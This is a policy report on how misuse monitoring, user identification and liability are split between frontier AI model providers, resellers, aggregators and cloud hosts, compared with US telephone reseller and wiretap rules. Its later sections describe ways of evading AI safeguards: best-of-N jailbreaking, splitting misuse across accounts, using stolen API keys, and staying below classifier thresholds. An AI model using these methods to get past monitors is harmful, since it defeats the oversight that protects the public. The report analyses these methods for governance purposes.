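# Dividing safety duties between frontier AI model providers and the businesses that resell them

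## Who sits between a frontier model and the person using it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build and run them, but many users never deal with those companies. They open a tutoring app or a shop's chat window, and the business behind it sends their messages to a model that another company runs. If a user asks for help with a crime, the company running the model may not know who is asking, but the business that took the user's name and card number has little control over the model.

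Telephone regulators have faced a similar problem. Carriers sell network capacity to other companies, which resell it under their own names, and regulators have had to decide who must help with a wiretap, who must know the caller's identity, and who is responsible for illegal calls. How well their decisions suit AI depends partly on how similar the two supply chains are.

A model provider runs a frontier model and sells access to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and get answers back. A wrapper company builds its own product on such an API. An aggregator sells access to other companies' models and adds little of its own. Wrapper companies and aggregators are both resellers. A cloud host is a cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, that offers model providers' models to its own customers.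 The end user is the person or organisation that finally uses the model.

### One request, there and back

In a hypothetical case, a company sells homework help to 200,000 users, and all their questions reach the model through one API account. Twenty of the users want help only with serious crimes.

When one of the twenty types a question, the homework company sees it first. The company can read the whole conversation, and it knows whatever it asked for at sign-up, perhaps a name and an email address, plus payment details if it charges. Its software adds instructions, such as to act as a patient tutor, and sends the text on with a key that identifies the company's account.

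On the simplest route, the text goes straight to the model provider. OpenAI learns which organisation sent the request, but can tell that organisation's users apart only if the organisation attaches a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guidance page for API customers, recommends these codes but does not require them. It also asks customers to hash email addresses or internal user IDs first, which means turning them into a string that is hard to reverse. Anthropic offers a similar optional field and tells developers to keep names, email addresses and phone numbers out of it. So even if a wrapper company follows all of this guidance, the model provider can tell the company's users apart but does not learn who they are.

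OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk. If an organisation's traffic repeatedly scores as high-risk, the organisation gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. When an organisation sends codes that identify its users, OpenAI can act against a single user. It can hold back a reply while it runs further checks, drop the request, or block the code entirely, which it currently cannot reverse. It currently restricts or blocks individual codes over suspicious biology or chemistry requests. For suspected cyberattacks, OpenAI may temporarily revoke one user's access if the organisation sends codes, and the entire organisation's access if it does not.

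A blocked person who opens a second account with the homework company gets a new code and starts again. Only the homework company can stop that, and OpenAI asks its customers to do so. Every answer also passes through the homework company, which can filter or withhold it before the user sees it.

An aggregator adds another company between the model provider and the user. The homework company might buy through OpenRouter, which again lets it attach a code for each user but does not require one. When a model provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter uses the code to create its own hashed identity and never forwards the original. If the homework company sends no codes, all 200,000 users share one identity at the model provider, and a block that one of them triggers can apply to the whole account. OpenRouter keeps data about each request, such as its length, but by default does not store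 prompts or answers. It makes exceptions for customers who opt in, for suspected child sexual abuse material, and for certain models where it or the model provider may keep traffic to prevent abuse. Vercel's rival service works in much the same way and passes the customer's code to whichever company serves the request, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. For visitors who have not signed in, Vercel advises sending a code for the session, so a returning visitor may well look like a new one.

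When customers rent a model through a cloud host, the company that built it may have no part in monitoring its use. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out the terms for AWS's model-rental service. Under those terms, AWS looks for breaches of its own policies and the model providers' policies. It keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and for most OpenAI models it keeps the traffic its software has flagged, though some customers qualify for no retention at all. AWS does not share what it retains with the model providers. If it suspects a violation, it may send the account holder questions, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the terms or fails to reply.

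Microsoft's equivalent service, Foundry, reverses these roles for Claude. Microsoft supplies the sign-in and access controls, while Anthropic runs the model and processes the data. This is true of both hosting options described in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, including the one on Microsoft's own infrastructure. For the models it sells directly, however, Microsoft itself analyses prompts and answers for abuse. It is therefore hard to tell who monitored a request just from knowing that it went through a cloud host.

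On these standard arrangements, the companies along the route are placed as follows.

| Company | Who the end user is | Who pays it | The conversation | Traffic from other customers | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper company | Whatever it asks for at sign-up | The end user, if it charges | All of it | Its own users only | Refuse, warn, close the user's account, switch to another model |
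| Aggregator (OpenRouter) | A code, if the wrapper company sends one | The wrapper company | Passes through; no storage by default | All its customers, across many model providers | Refuse, stop serving the wrapper company, offer another model |
| Cloud host that runs its own checks (AWS) | A code at most | The wrapper company | Passes through; up to 30 days' storage for some models | All its customers for the models it hosts | Refuse some requests, question or suspend the wrapper company |
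| Model provider, reached directly (OpenAI) | A code, if the wrapper company sends one | The wrapper company | Whatever the wrapper company sends | All its direct customers | Delay, refuse, warn, block one code or the whole organisation, retrain the model |

In the table, "changing the model" means different things for the homework company and the model provider. The homework company can switch models or rewrite the instructions it gives the model in an afternoon, but only the provider can retrain a model to refuse a kind of request from everyone. The table also applies only if each company deals openly with the next. A relay does not, because it is an unauthorised reseller that pools accounts and hides its customers.

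### The telephone chain

A phone call that begins with a reseller also passes through several companies. The caller buys service from the reseller, which buys from a facilities-based carrier, one that owns or runs network equipment. That carrier puts the call on the public network, and other carriers may pass it along before a receiving carrier delivers it to the person called.

Two kinds of telephone reseller are common. A mobile virtual network operator (MVNO) leases capacity from a mobile network at wholesale prices and sells it under its own brand. Its customers may not know whose network they are using, according to TechTarget's *mobile virtual network operator (MVNO)*. An internet-telephony reseller works the same way, but with calls that travel over the internet. The US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), counts both as voice service providers and requires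 both to register in a database that lists companies and their measures against illegal calls. By July 2026 that database held over 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026).

In May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the division of labour into its rules. Under the definitions in its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a reseller that deals directly with the caller "initiates" the call, and the carrier whose equipment puts it on the network "originates" it. In a chain of several resellers, those in the middle do neither, because the FCC understands them to buy and sell service without technically being in the path of the call. The FCC would still require them to keep illegal traffic off the service they resell. An AI aggregator such as OpenRouter differs from these middle resellers because prompts pass through its systems,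 which is how it can screen them for child abuse material.

The FCC also says a company can be facilities-based for some calls and a reseller for others, so its duties depend on the call. Microsoft's two arrangements suggest that duties for AI should likewise depend on who ran the model for a given request.

Some businesses in the chain do not know they are in it. Numeracle, a company that commented on the FCC's plans, gave the example of a firm that sells practice-management software to doctors and adds automated appointment reminders. Such a firm probably does not think of itself as a telephone company, and Numeracle thought it unclear whether the FCC's call-signing rules applied to it. A wrapper company that adds a chat window to existing software is in much the same position. AI statutes have their own names for these roles, which do not always match the commercial names.

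Unlike a model request, a phone call reaches a second person, who can complain to their own carrier. A model's response returns to the person who sent the request, and anyone harmed by what that person does next has no relationship with any of the companies that handled the request.

### Which way is upstream

The AI and telephone industries use "upstream" in opposite directions. Under the FCC's proposed definitions, a telephone company is upstream of another if it is closer to where the call began, and downstream if it is closer to the person called. The existing rules already use the words this way. A reseller is therefore upstream of the carrier it buys from, and the FCC's know-your-upstream-provider rule requires a carrier to vet the companies that hand it calls.

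Writers on AI use "upstream" and "downstream" to follow the product from supplier to customer. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) calls the companies that build models upstream developers and the businesses that put them to use downstream deployers. OpenRouter likewise describes sending a user's code "upstream" to the model provider. The homework company is therefore downstream of its supplier, whereas a telephone reseller in the same commercial position is upstream of its supplier.

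People also use "upstream" inconsistently within each field. One coalition that commented to the FCC described wholesale carriers as upstream of the resellers they serve. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry body called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), uses the word for a developer's suppliers in one place and for a cloud platform's customers in another. From here on, this report uses "upstream" only for telephone companies, to mean nearer the caller, and refers to AI companies by their roles.

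### Three duties to divide

"Safety duties" loosely refers to three jobs. Detecting misuse means searching traffic for forbidden or dangerous requests, which requires access to the text, preferably from many customers at once. Knowing who the user is means establishing a real identity and keeping it up to date, which requires a direct relationship with the person. Answering for harm means paying compensation or a penalty afterwards, which requires only that a court or regulator can reach the company, even if the company has neither the text nor the user's name.

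A lawmaker can give all three to one company or divide them among several, and can even split a single duty. The FCC already requires the originating carrier to know its customers, and requires every voice provider to take reasonable steps against high volumes of illegal traffic from the companies that hand it calls. But a carrier's customer may be a reseller. The FCC's proposed definitions separate the "customer", who buys the service, from the "end user", who consumes it, and a carrier can know the customer well without knowing who the end user is. Similarly, a model provider can verify the holder of an API account without knowing who uses the model through it.

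Knowledge and control are divided among different companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who know their models' weaknesses but not how anyone will use them, and smaller businesses that adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. Because no party has all the relevant information, the paper concludes that placing the full burden on any one of them makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. The paper is about regulated firms, such as banks, that use AI agents which act unpredictably. A user with criminal intent is a different hazard, but the information is divided in the same way.

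CoSAI starts from the opposite principle, that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, because shared ownership leads to finger-pointing when something goes wrong. It makes the application developer (here, the wrapper company) responsible for user access controls, and whoever serves the model responsible for monitoring outputs. The difference between the two positions is smaller than it sounds, since CoSAI also spreads the work over several companies. Its scheme works best when a fault can be traced to a particular layer. In one of its examples, an attacker tricks a chatbot into exposing personal data from a connected database, and an investigator can ask which layer's controls failed. With the twenty users of the homework service, there may be no such fault. The sign-up page works, the model answers as it would answer anyone, and the evidence of a crime appears only when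 somebody connects the text with the person.

That requires the companies to share some information. NTIA wanted it to flow in both directions, with developers explaining intended uses and deployers reporting actual effects. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) adds a practical reason, which is that the business that faces the customer may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk and needs a way to pass problems to a supplier who can. The user codes are a narrow channel of this kind, through which the wrapper company sends a code and receives a warning or a block.

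The homework company's twenty dangerous users are one in every 10,000. Suppose the model provider spots their requests. Without codes, it sees only a single customer that occasionally behaves badly, and if it cuts that customer off, 199,980 other people lose their tutor. Codes would let it block just the twenty users, though it still wouldn't know their names. The homework company could supply any names it has, but it may never have read the conversations, and it can't see what the same twenty people ask through other companies' products.

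## Why wiretap law makes a telephone reseller answer only for its own equipment

Suppose the police already suspect one of the homework company's twenty dangerous users, and a court lets them tap that person's phone. The suspect buys service from a reseller that owns no network equipment. The reseller can supply a name and billing address, but it has no recording to give because the calls run through another company's switches. US law deals with this by making each company responsible for the equipment it runs.

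The U.S. Congress passed the wiretap law, the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), in 1994. The FBI had asked for it because digital technology was making phone networks harder to tap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. CALEA required carriers to build networks that could carry out authorized wiretaps. It gave the police no new power to listen, and they still need a court order or other legal authority. A carrier's delivery of a named target's communications to the authorities is usually called lawful intercept.

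### What a carrier must be able to do

Under section 102, a telecommunications carrier is a company that transmits or switches communications "as a common carrier for hire", meaning it offers the service to the general public. Mobile operators count. So does any company whose switching or transmission service has replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service, if the FCC finds that including it would serve the public interest. A company does not count to the extent that it provides "information services", such as storing or processing data for its customers.

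Section 103 lists four things a carrier's network must be able to do once the authorities have an order:

1. Isolate one subscriber's communications and let the authorities intercept them as they happen, without picking up anyone else's.
2. Isolate call-identifying information, such as the numbers dialled, if it is reasonably available to the carrier.
3. Deliver both in a form that the authorities can send on to a place of their own.
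4. Do this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's privacy and keeping the wiretap secret.

The Attorney General tells carriers how many wiretaps they should be able to run at once. Under section 105, an interception inside a carrier's switching premises can start only with lawful authority and the active involvement of a carrier employee.

The police cannot use CALEA to dictate how a carrier designs its network. The law does not require a carrier to decrypt what a subscriber has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

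Even this short list took years to turn into working equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the technical standard was 16 months late by March 1997. The FBI and the industry argued over details such as whether investigators should hear the people left on hold in a suspect's conference call. The deadline for carriers moved from October 1998 to June 2002.

### Resellers and payphones

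The FCC addressed resellers in a single paragraph of its *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999). CALEA generally applies to resellers because they are carriers, but they are responsible only for their own facilities, not for the underlying network of the carrier whose service they resell. A reseller that runs its own switch must therefore make that switch tappable, while one that only signs up customers and sends bills has nothing to modify.

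The FCC fully exempted payphone owners for two reasons. Congress had aimed the law at the parts of the public network where the police had always served most of their wiretap orders, and payphone owners, unlike the carriers that supply their phone lines, lack "the information and the means" to carry out a wiretap.

The FCC's two decisions suggest that the duty to intercept falls on the company that runs the equipment, even if another company bills the caller. The FCC did not announce this as a general principle, but other parts of CALEA fit it. Equipment makers must supply the features carriers need, at a reasonable charge. A court can enforce the law against a carrier only if the police have no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier's facilities. If a suspect's mobile phone moves to another company's network, the carrier that loses access must make available the name of the company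 that now has access.

Technical control determines which of the covered companies must act, but it does not explain which industries the law covers. In 1994, the U.S. Congress exempted internet companies, even though they controlled their servers as fully as telephone companies controlled their switches. Lawmakers chose the covered industries for other reasons, including privacy and a wish not to hold back new services. The reseller rule also leaves no obvious gap, because the carrier whose service is resold has its own duty.

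British law, by contrast, treats a reseller with no equipment as an operator in its own right. Section 261 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines a telecommunications service as one that gives people access to a telecommunication system, "whether or not one provided by the person providing the service". If a judicial commissioner approves, the government can give the reseller a technical capability notice, which is an order to build or maintain the means to help with interception. Ministers must first consider the number of users, the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. A reseller without a switch could presumably argue that tapping one is not feasible, so the outcome may often be the same in both countries. But a British reseller has to argue its own case, while an American one can rely on a general rule.

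### When two companies each hold part of the information

Internet telephony made the American rule harder to apply, because one company may supply the internet connection and another the phone service that runs over it. In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to both facilities-based broadband companies and providers of interconnected internet telephony, which can exchange calls with the ordinary phone network. A federal appeals court upheld the extension in June 2006.

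The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) gave all of these companies the same deadline, 14 May 2007, partly to stop criminals from moving to networks with later deadlines. People misusing AI could similarly move to unmonitored resellers if a law required monitoring at only some of them.

The FCC also had to consider who should supply the call-identifying information. In 2004 it had suggested that if both the broadband company and the telephony company could reasonably provide a piece of information, both should have a duty to do so and should cooperate. Companies told the FCC that each could reach different parts of the information, and several argued that a broadband company could not reasonably extract the details of calls made through an unrelated telephony service. The FCC left the question to the industry's standards bodies,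 so its suggestion of a shared duty never became a rule. That suggestion is still closer to the situation of AI companies than the 1999 ruling is.

A carrier can hire a "trusted third party", a specialist firm that connects to the carrier's equipment and manages wiretaps remotely. The FCC thought this might suit smaller carriers. The carrier is still responsible for delivering the right information on time and protecting its subscribers' privacy, and it cannot excuse a failure by blaming the specialist. The specialist has no CALEA duties of its own and does not need to register, according to the FCC's guidance page. A small wrapper company could likewise hire a firm to monitor its users' conversations, and lawmakers could hold the wrapper company responsible for the result.

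Section 109 lets a carrier ask the FCC to find that compliance is not "reasonably achievable" for equipment, facilities or services introduced after 1 January 1995. The test is whether compliance would impose "significant difficulty or expense" on the carrier or its users. The FCC must consider ten listed factors, including public safety, privacy, phone rates, competition and the carrier's finances, plus anything else it thinks appropriate. In 1999 it said it would count only the extra cost of making equipment tappable and would require carriers to support their claims with detailed figures.

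A carrier that wins can ask the Department of Justice to pay the extra cost, and if the department declines, the law treats the carrier as compliant for the equipment in question. The FCC expected such relief only in extraordinary cases, and a carrier must show that it made active and sustained efforts to comply. The government therefore has to decide whether a very expensive wiretap capability is worth paying for. A similar test could spare a tiny wrapper company from building its own monitoring system, but its traffic would go unchecked unless the model provider or someone else monitored it.

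### Following a suspect and finding one

Lawful intercept and misuse monitoring both involve a company handling private messages for the sake of safety, but they are different jobs.

| | Lawful intercept | Misuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The authorities, with a court order or other legal authority | The company, by searching its own traffic |
| Whose messages it involves | The target's, and those of people in contact with the target | Potentially every user's |
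| What the company must judge | Whether the order is valid and which traffic it covers | Whether a request is dangerous or against the rules |
| What the user notices | Nothing, if it works properly | Perhaps a refusal, a warning or a block |
| Who decides what happens next | The authorities | The company, at least at first |

A carrier can intercept a call without understanding it because someone else has already decided that the caller is worth investigating. The homework company's model provider has no suspect to start with, so it has to screen everyone's requests to find the twenty dangerous users. Section 103 of CALEA, by contrast, requires carriers to keep everyone else's communications out of the wiretap. CALEA is therefore a poor precedent for a law that would require general monitoring. If lawmakers want such monitoring for other reasons, CALEA can at most help them decide which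 company should do it.

A telephone reseller without equipment never handles the call, which is why the FCC could excuse it from intercepting, but an AI wrapper company's software handles every prompt and answer. If the 1999 rule for telephone resellers applied to the wrapper company, it would have a real duty, because it would answer for its own facilities, including the servers through which the whole conversation passes. The closest AI equivalent of a payphone owner would be a shop that sells subscriptions to a model provider's own app and never handles the messages.

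A telephone carrier can usually find a target's line from the phone number alone, even if a reseller bills the customer, but a model provider may have only the homework company's API key. If the police gave the provider a user's name, it could not pick out that person's requests unless the homework company had labeled each user's requests with a code and told the provider whose code it was. Both companies handle the text, but only the homework company can tie it to an account, so technical control is split. The FCC suggested in 2004 that two companies able to supply the same information should share the duty and cooperate. That approach suits this arrangement better than looking for one company in control.

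The decryption limit also applies to the user codes. A model ordinarily needs readable text to produce an answer, so the company running it can seldom say that encryption kept it from seeing a conversation. But if the homework company hashes its users' email addresses, the model provider didn't create the hash and can't easily reverse it. By CALEA's logic, the model provider would have no duty to work out whose address it was, though the homework company could look it up.

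The rule about mobile phones that change networks might be easier to apply to AI than the reseller rule. An aggregator can send a user's consecutive requests to different model providers. If it had to record which provider served each request, investigators could follow the user's activity across providers. The aggregator would not need to keep the conversations or judge whether they were dangerous.

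It is also easier to check whether a carrier has done its job. Investigators who ask for a suspect's calls can find out whether the carrier can deliver them, but nobody can easily tell how many dangerous requests a monitoring system has missed. A duty to monitor would need some other test, and the long argument over wiretap standards suggests that companies and the government would struggle to agree on one.

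### Whether wiretap law reaches AI companies

CALEA probably does not require AI companies to build wiretap access. It defines an information service as a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" or otherwise handling information via telecommunications. A model that receives a prompt over the internet and generates an answer closely fits that definition. The U.S. Congress excluded information services from both the definition of a carrier and the requirements of section 103. This conclusion is based on the statute's wording, not on a ruling about AI.

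CALEA has come to cover more companies since Congress passed it. The House committee's report listed internet service providers among the excluded companies, but eleven years later the FCC extended the law to broadband companies after finding that their service had replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service. The FCC can make that finding only for companies that switch or transmit communications, and a chatbot answers the user itself instead of connecting the user to someone else. When an AI agent makes a phone call, however, a telephone company has to carry it, and that company's usual wiretap duties apply.

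AI companies still have to obey court orders, though they don't have to design their systems for wiretaps in advance. According to the House report, which the FCC quoted in 1999, information services "can be wiretapped pursuant to court order" and their owners must cooperate. A court could presumably order an AI company to hand over a suspect's messages as they arrive, but the company might have no tool for separating them from everyone else's.

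Investigators would normally use a search warrant rather than a wiretap order to get conversations that a company has already stored, because US courts limit "interception" under the main federal wiretap statute to communications captured during transmission.

With the right warrants, investigators could combine the companies' separate records. They could get a suspect's name and user code from the homework company, then ask the model provider for the requests that carried the code. If the requests went through OpenRouter, they might need its help too, because it replaces the homework company's code with an identity of its own. This works only if the companies have kept the records and investigators already have a suspect or a suspicious request. If no company is already monitoring for misuse, perhaps nobody will report one.

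### When spies get into the wiretap system

A system that can pick out one person's calls for the police can also be valuable to an intruder. In September 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had broken into at least eight US communications companies, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Later reports put the number at nine or more. The victims included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and the hackers targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate (Gallagher, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, 2026).

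The hackers stole call records and a limited number of private communications. They also copied some information that the FBI (2025) described as "subject to court-ordered US law enforcement requests". Such information could show a foreign government which of its agents US authorities are watching.

Sources differ on how far the hackers got into the wiretap equipment itself. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that they had accessed the systems that handle legal requests. The law firm Alston & Bird relayed a more cautious account from congressional researchers, that the group "may have infiltrated" a system built for court-approved access. The hackers do not seem to have entered the networks through wiretap access, since the FCC attributed the break-ins to publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Salt Typhoon is therefore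 good evidence that intruders will target wiretap information, but weaker evidence that CALEA's requirements made the networks easier to enter.

AI companies would face a similar risk if a law made them keep more records. Stored prompts can contain medical questions, business plans and confessions. If model providers also had to collect customers' verified names from every reseller, each provider would hold a searchable archive of what identifiable people had asked across thousands of products. Leaving the names with the wrapper companies makes misuse harder to investigate, but a thief who breaks into the model provider gets less. A wrapper company that stores conversations beside its customer accounts has the same problem on a smaller scale.

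In January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC responded to the hacks by reinterpreting CALEA. It ruled that section 105, which covers who can start an interception, also required carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It said carriers would be unlikely to meet that duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password to log in, and that failing to fix known flaws would appear to breach it. The FCC also proposed rules that would have made many communications companies, including wireless resellers and MVNOs, write and follow cybersecurity plans. A reseller without equipment has nothing to make tappable under CALEA, but it still has customer records and computer systems to protect.

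Two commissioners, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, dissented (Lide, *FCC Responds to Cybersecurity Threats with CALEA Ruling*). Carr became chairman, and three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. The FCC withdrew it in November 2025 and dropped the proposed rules as well. It held that it could not enforce its own view of CALEA without first making rules, and that only the courts could enforce the statute directly. It added that section 105 covers only interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", not its whole network. It also objected that the earlier commission had acted without asking for public comment.

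In place of the ruling, the FCC pointed to carriers' voluntary commitments, including faster software fixes, tighter access controls and more sharing of threat information. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the hacks had shown how few incentives force companies to fix such weaknesses. A carrier that is slow to keep a voluntary commitment breaks no rule by delaying, though some carriers have security duties under state law, and publicly traded companies must disclose serious incidents.

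In June 2022, well before the hacks, a report commissioned by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned the government of "major structural vulnerabilities" in the country's phone networks. Gallagher found that the agency kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks, though this is hard to establish. The report warned about an old signalling system called SS7, but former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 only for early reconnaissance and not to break in.

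The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2026 to create security standards for the industry. The standards would also be voluntary, with an optional certificate for companies that independent assessors decide have followed them. Under the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026), the certificate would be open to carriers and to other businesses in the telecommunications supply chain for which the working group develops standards. Resellers could seek it on the same terms as the carriers they buy from.

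## Which company can detect misuse of a model

Without a named suspect, some company has to find the requests of the homework service's twenty misusers in the traffic of 200,000 people. The model provider seems a likely candidate because, on the simplest route, it processes every request. Whether it can spot the twenty depends on how much request data it keeps afterwards and whether it runs the model itself or leaves that to a cloud host.

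### What model providers check and keep

Model providers rely first on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as ordinary chemistry homework and probable weapons questions. The classifiers score prompts and answers automatically, and employees may later read some of the flagged text.

By default, OpenAI logs API traffic to look for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Customers with sensitive data can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI stores neither prompts nor answers once it has replied. A lighter option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse logs but lets other features store them. OpenAI makes customers that get either option responsible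 for ensuring that their own users follow its policies.

OpenAI can also withdraw these privileges. If it considers doing so reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can notify a customer in writing and begin keeping content that its classifiers flag on particular models, so that staff can read it. Whatever the customer's arrangement, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

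Anthropic's rules depend more on the model. It calls models whose abilities create a higher risk of misuse "Covered Models". Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three versions of Claude Fable, which any commercial customer can use, and three of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers from these models to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them, with some temporary exceptions. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, automated systems have flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

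For its other models, Anthropic's published statements differ slightly on how long it keeps ordinary API conversations. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says Anthropic deletes them within 30 days, while *API and data retention* says it does not retain them by default. Both pages say Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, and the second adds that this applies even to customers with zero data retention. Anthropic may keep the classifier's score for up to seven years.

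Google keeps prompts, answers and any added context from its Gemini API for 55 days to detect violations, and authorised employees may read what its systems flag, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. In September 2025, Google described looser rules for its cloud business, which logged prompts only for customers without an invoiced billing account and let even those customers apply to opt out. Invoiced accounts tend to belong to larger businesses, so the logging could have covered a hobbyist but not a wrapper company with hundreds of thousands of users.

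### What a single request cannot show

A classifier that judges one request at a time will miss misuse spread across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which a person sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Any one variation might pass for clumsy phrasing. Anthropic says its classifiers also need to examine many requests together to detect larger operations, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports a similar example from OpenAI, in which each request looks like ordinary research but together the requests suggest an attempted cyberattack.

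Zero data retention used to rule out this kind of comparison between interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety systems OpenAI ran for customers with zero data retention evaluated each interaction individually. If someone had tried a hundred variations of a request through one of those customers, the systems would have checked each one with no record of the earlier attempts.

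Misuse can also be spread across several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over a few months of 2026, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, and says that some of it involved business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials. The most sophisticated misuse, it says, was divided into many tasks across different sessions and accounts. Anthropic gives no numbers or details of individual cases, and it was announcing a monitoring product at the time, so its account establishes that the problem exists but not how common it is.

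Stolen credentials are the clearest case in which the wrapper company cannot help detect misuse. A thief who has the homework company's API key can send requests straight to the model provider, bypassing the company's software, so the company would see nothing except perhaps a larger bill. The provider might notice that the account's requests had shifted from algebra to computer networks, but only if it had kept enough of the old traffic to know what was normal. If the thief divided the work among keys stolen from five companies, none of the companies would see any of the requests, and the provider would have to connect the accounts itself.

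### When a cloud host serves the model

Only the company that holds the traffic can make these comparisons, and on a cloud platform that company may not be the one that built the model. The standard arrangements differ even for the same model.

| Route to the model | Who checks for misuse | Who holds stored prompts and answers | What the model's builder receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's or Anthropic's own API | The model provider | The model provider | Everything the customer sends |
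| Claude through Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Everything the customer sends |
| Claude Fable through Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No prompts or answers |
| OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for flagged traffic | No prompts or answers |
| OpenAI's models sold directly by Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, for samples that people may review | No prompts or answers |

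Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. In the first, Anthropic processes the data under the same retention policy as its own API. In the second, retained data stays in Google's environment.

Microsoft has published the steps it follows to detect misuse of OpenAI's models. Classifiers first label prompts and answers by type and severity of harm. A second system analyses the customer's behaviour over time and treats repeated attempts to get round the safeguards as a sign of intent. Another AI model reviews a sample of what these systems flag, and authorised employees step in if the automated review's confidence is too low. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, which usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

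Customers can apply to Microsoft to turn off storage and human review. Automated checks may continue, but Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. Microsoft may also ask a customer whose traffic shows severe or recurring abuse to turn human review back on. It stores text awaiting review separately for each customer's resource, which protects confidentiality but presumably makes it harder for reviewers to compare customers.

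Amazon's arrangement changed within months, largely over who would see the data. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS customers could use it on Bedrock only if they agreed to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which required 30 days' storage and human review. For every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Securosis, a security research firm, argued that if the data didn't stay inside AWS, Bedrock was Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

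The data now stays with AWS. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting called "aws_review", under which AWS itself carries out the human review that Anthropic requires. Customers who chose the old data-sharing setting can keep it, but AWS says it shares nothing with model providers under that setting. Customers who have not agreed to review get an error when they try to use Claude Fable.

Anthropic can thus require that someone review the traffic without seeing any of it itself. Telephone carriers have a somewhat similar arrangement with the specialist firms that carry out wiretaps for them, but US law holds the carrier responsible for the firm's failures, whereas Anthropic and AWS have settled their responsibilities between themselves. The arrangement also means that if someone sends half of a project through Anthropic's API and half through Bedrock, each company has only part of the evidence.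 AWS's pages on retention and abuse detection do not mention passing warnings to Anthropic.

Because AWS stores all Claude Fable traffic, it can later search for a pattern among requests that seemed harmless when they arrived. With most OpenAI models, a user who kept every request below the classifiers' threshold would leave no stored text to search later. For older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, AWS stores nothing, whatever setting the customer chooses.

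### What the homework company knows about its users

A model provider usually has some idea what a product is for, because the reseller's instructions to the model arrive with each request. If the product is a homework helper, the provider can see that the model has been told to act as a patient tutor. When a user asks about explosives, though, the provider does not know whether that person is 14 or 40, or whether they opened the account yesterday or have been working through a chemistry course since September. The homework company may know all of this, and may also have several years of conversations, while the provider has 30 days of them.

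A company that resells a model as a homework helper can use a simpler test for misuse than the model's provider can. The provider also serves hospitals, security firms and novelists, whose odd questions are often legitimate, so it has to judge whether a question is dangerous. The homework company only has to decide whether a question is homework. It can refuse a request for help breaking into a computer network as off topic, without working out what the person intends.

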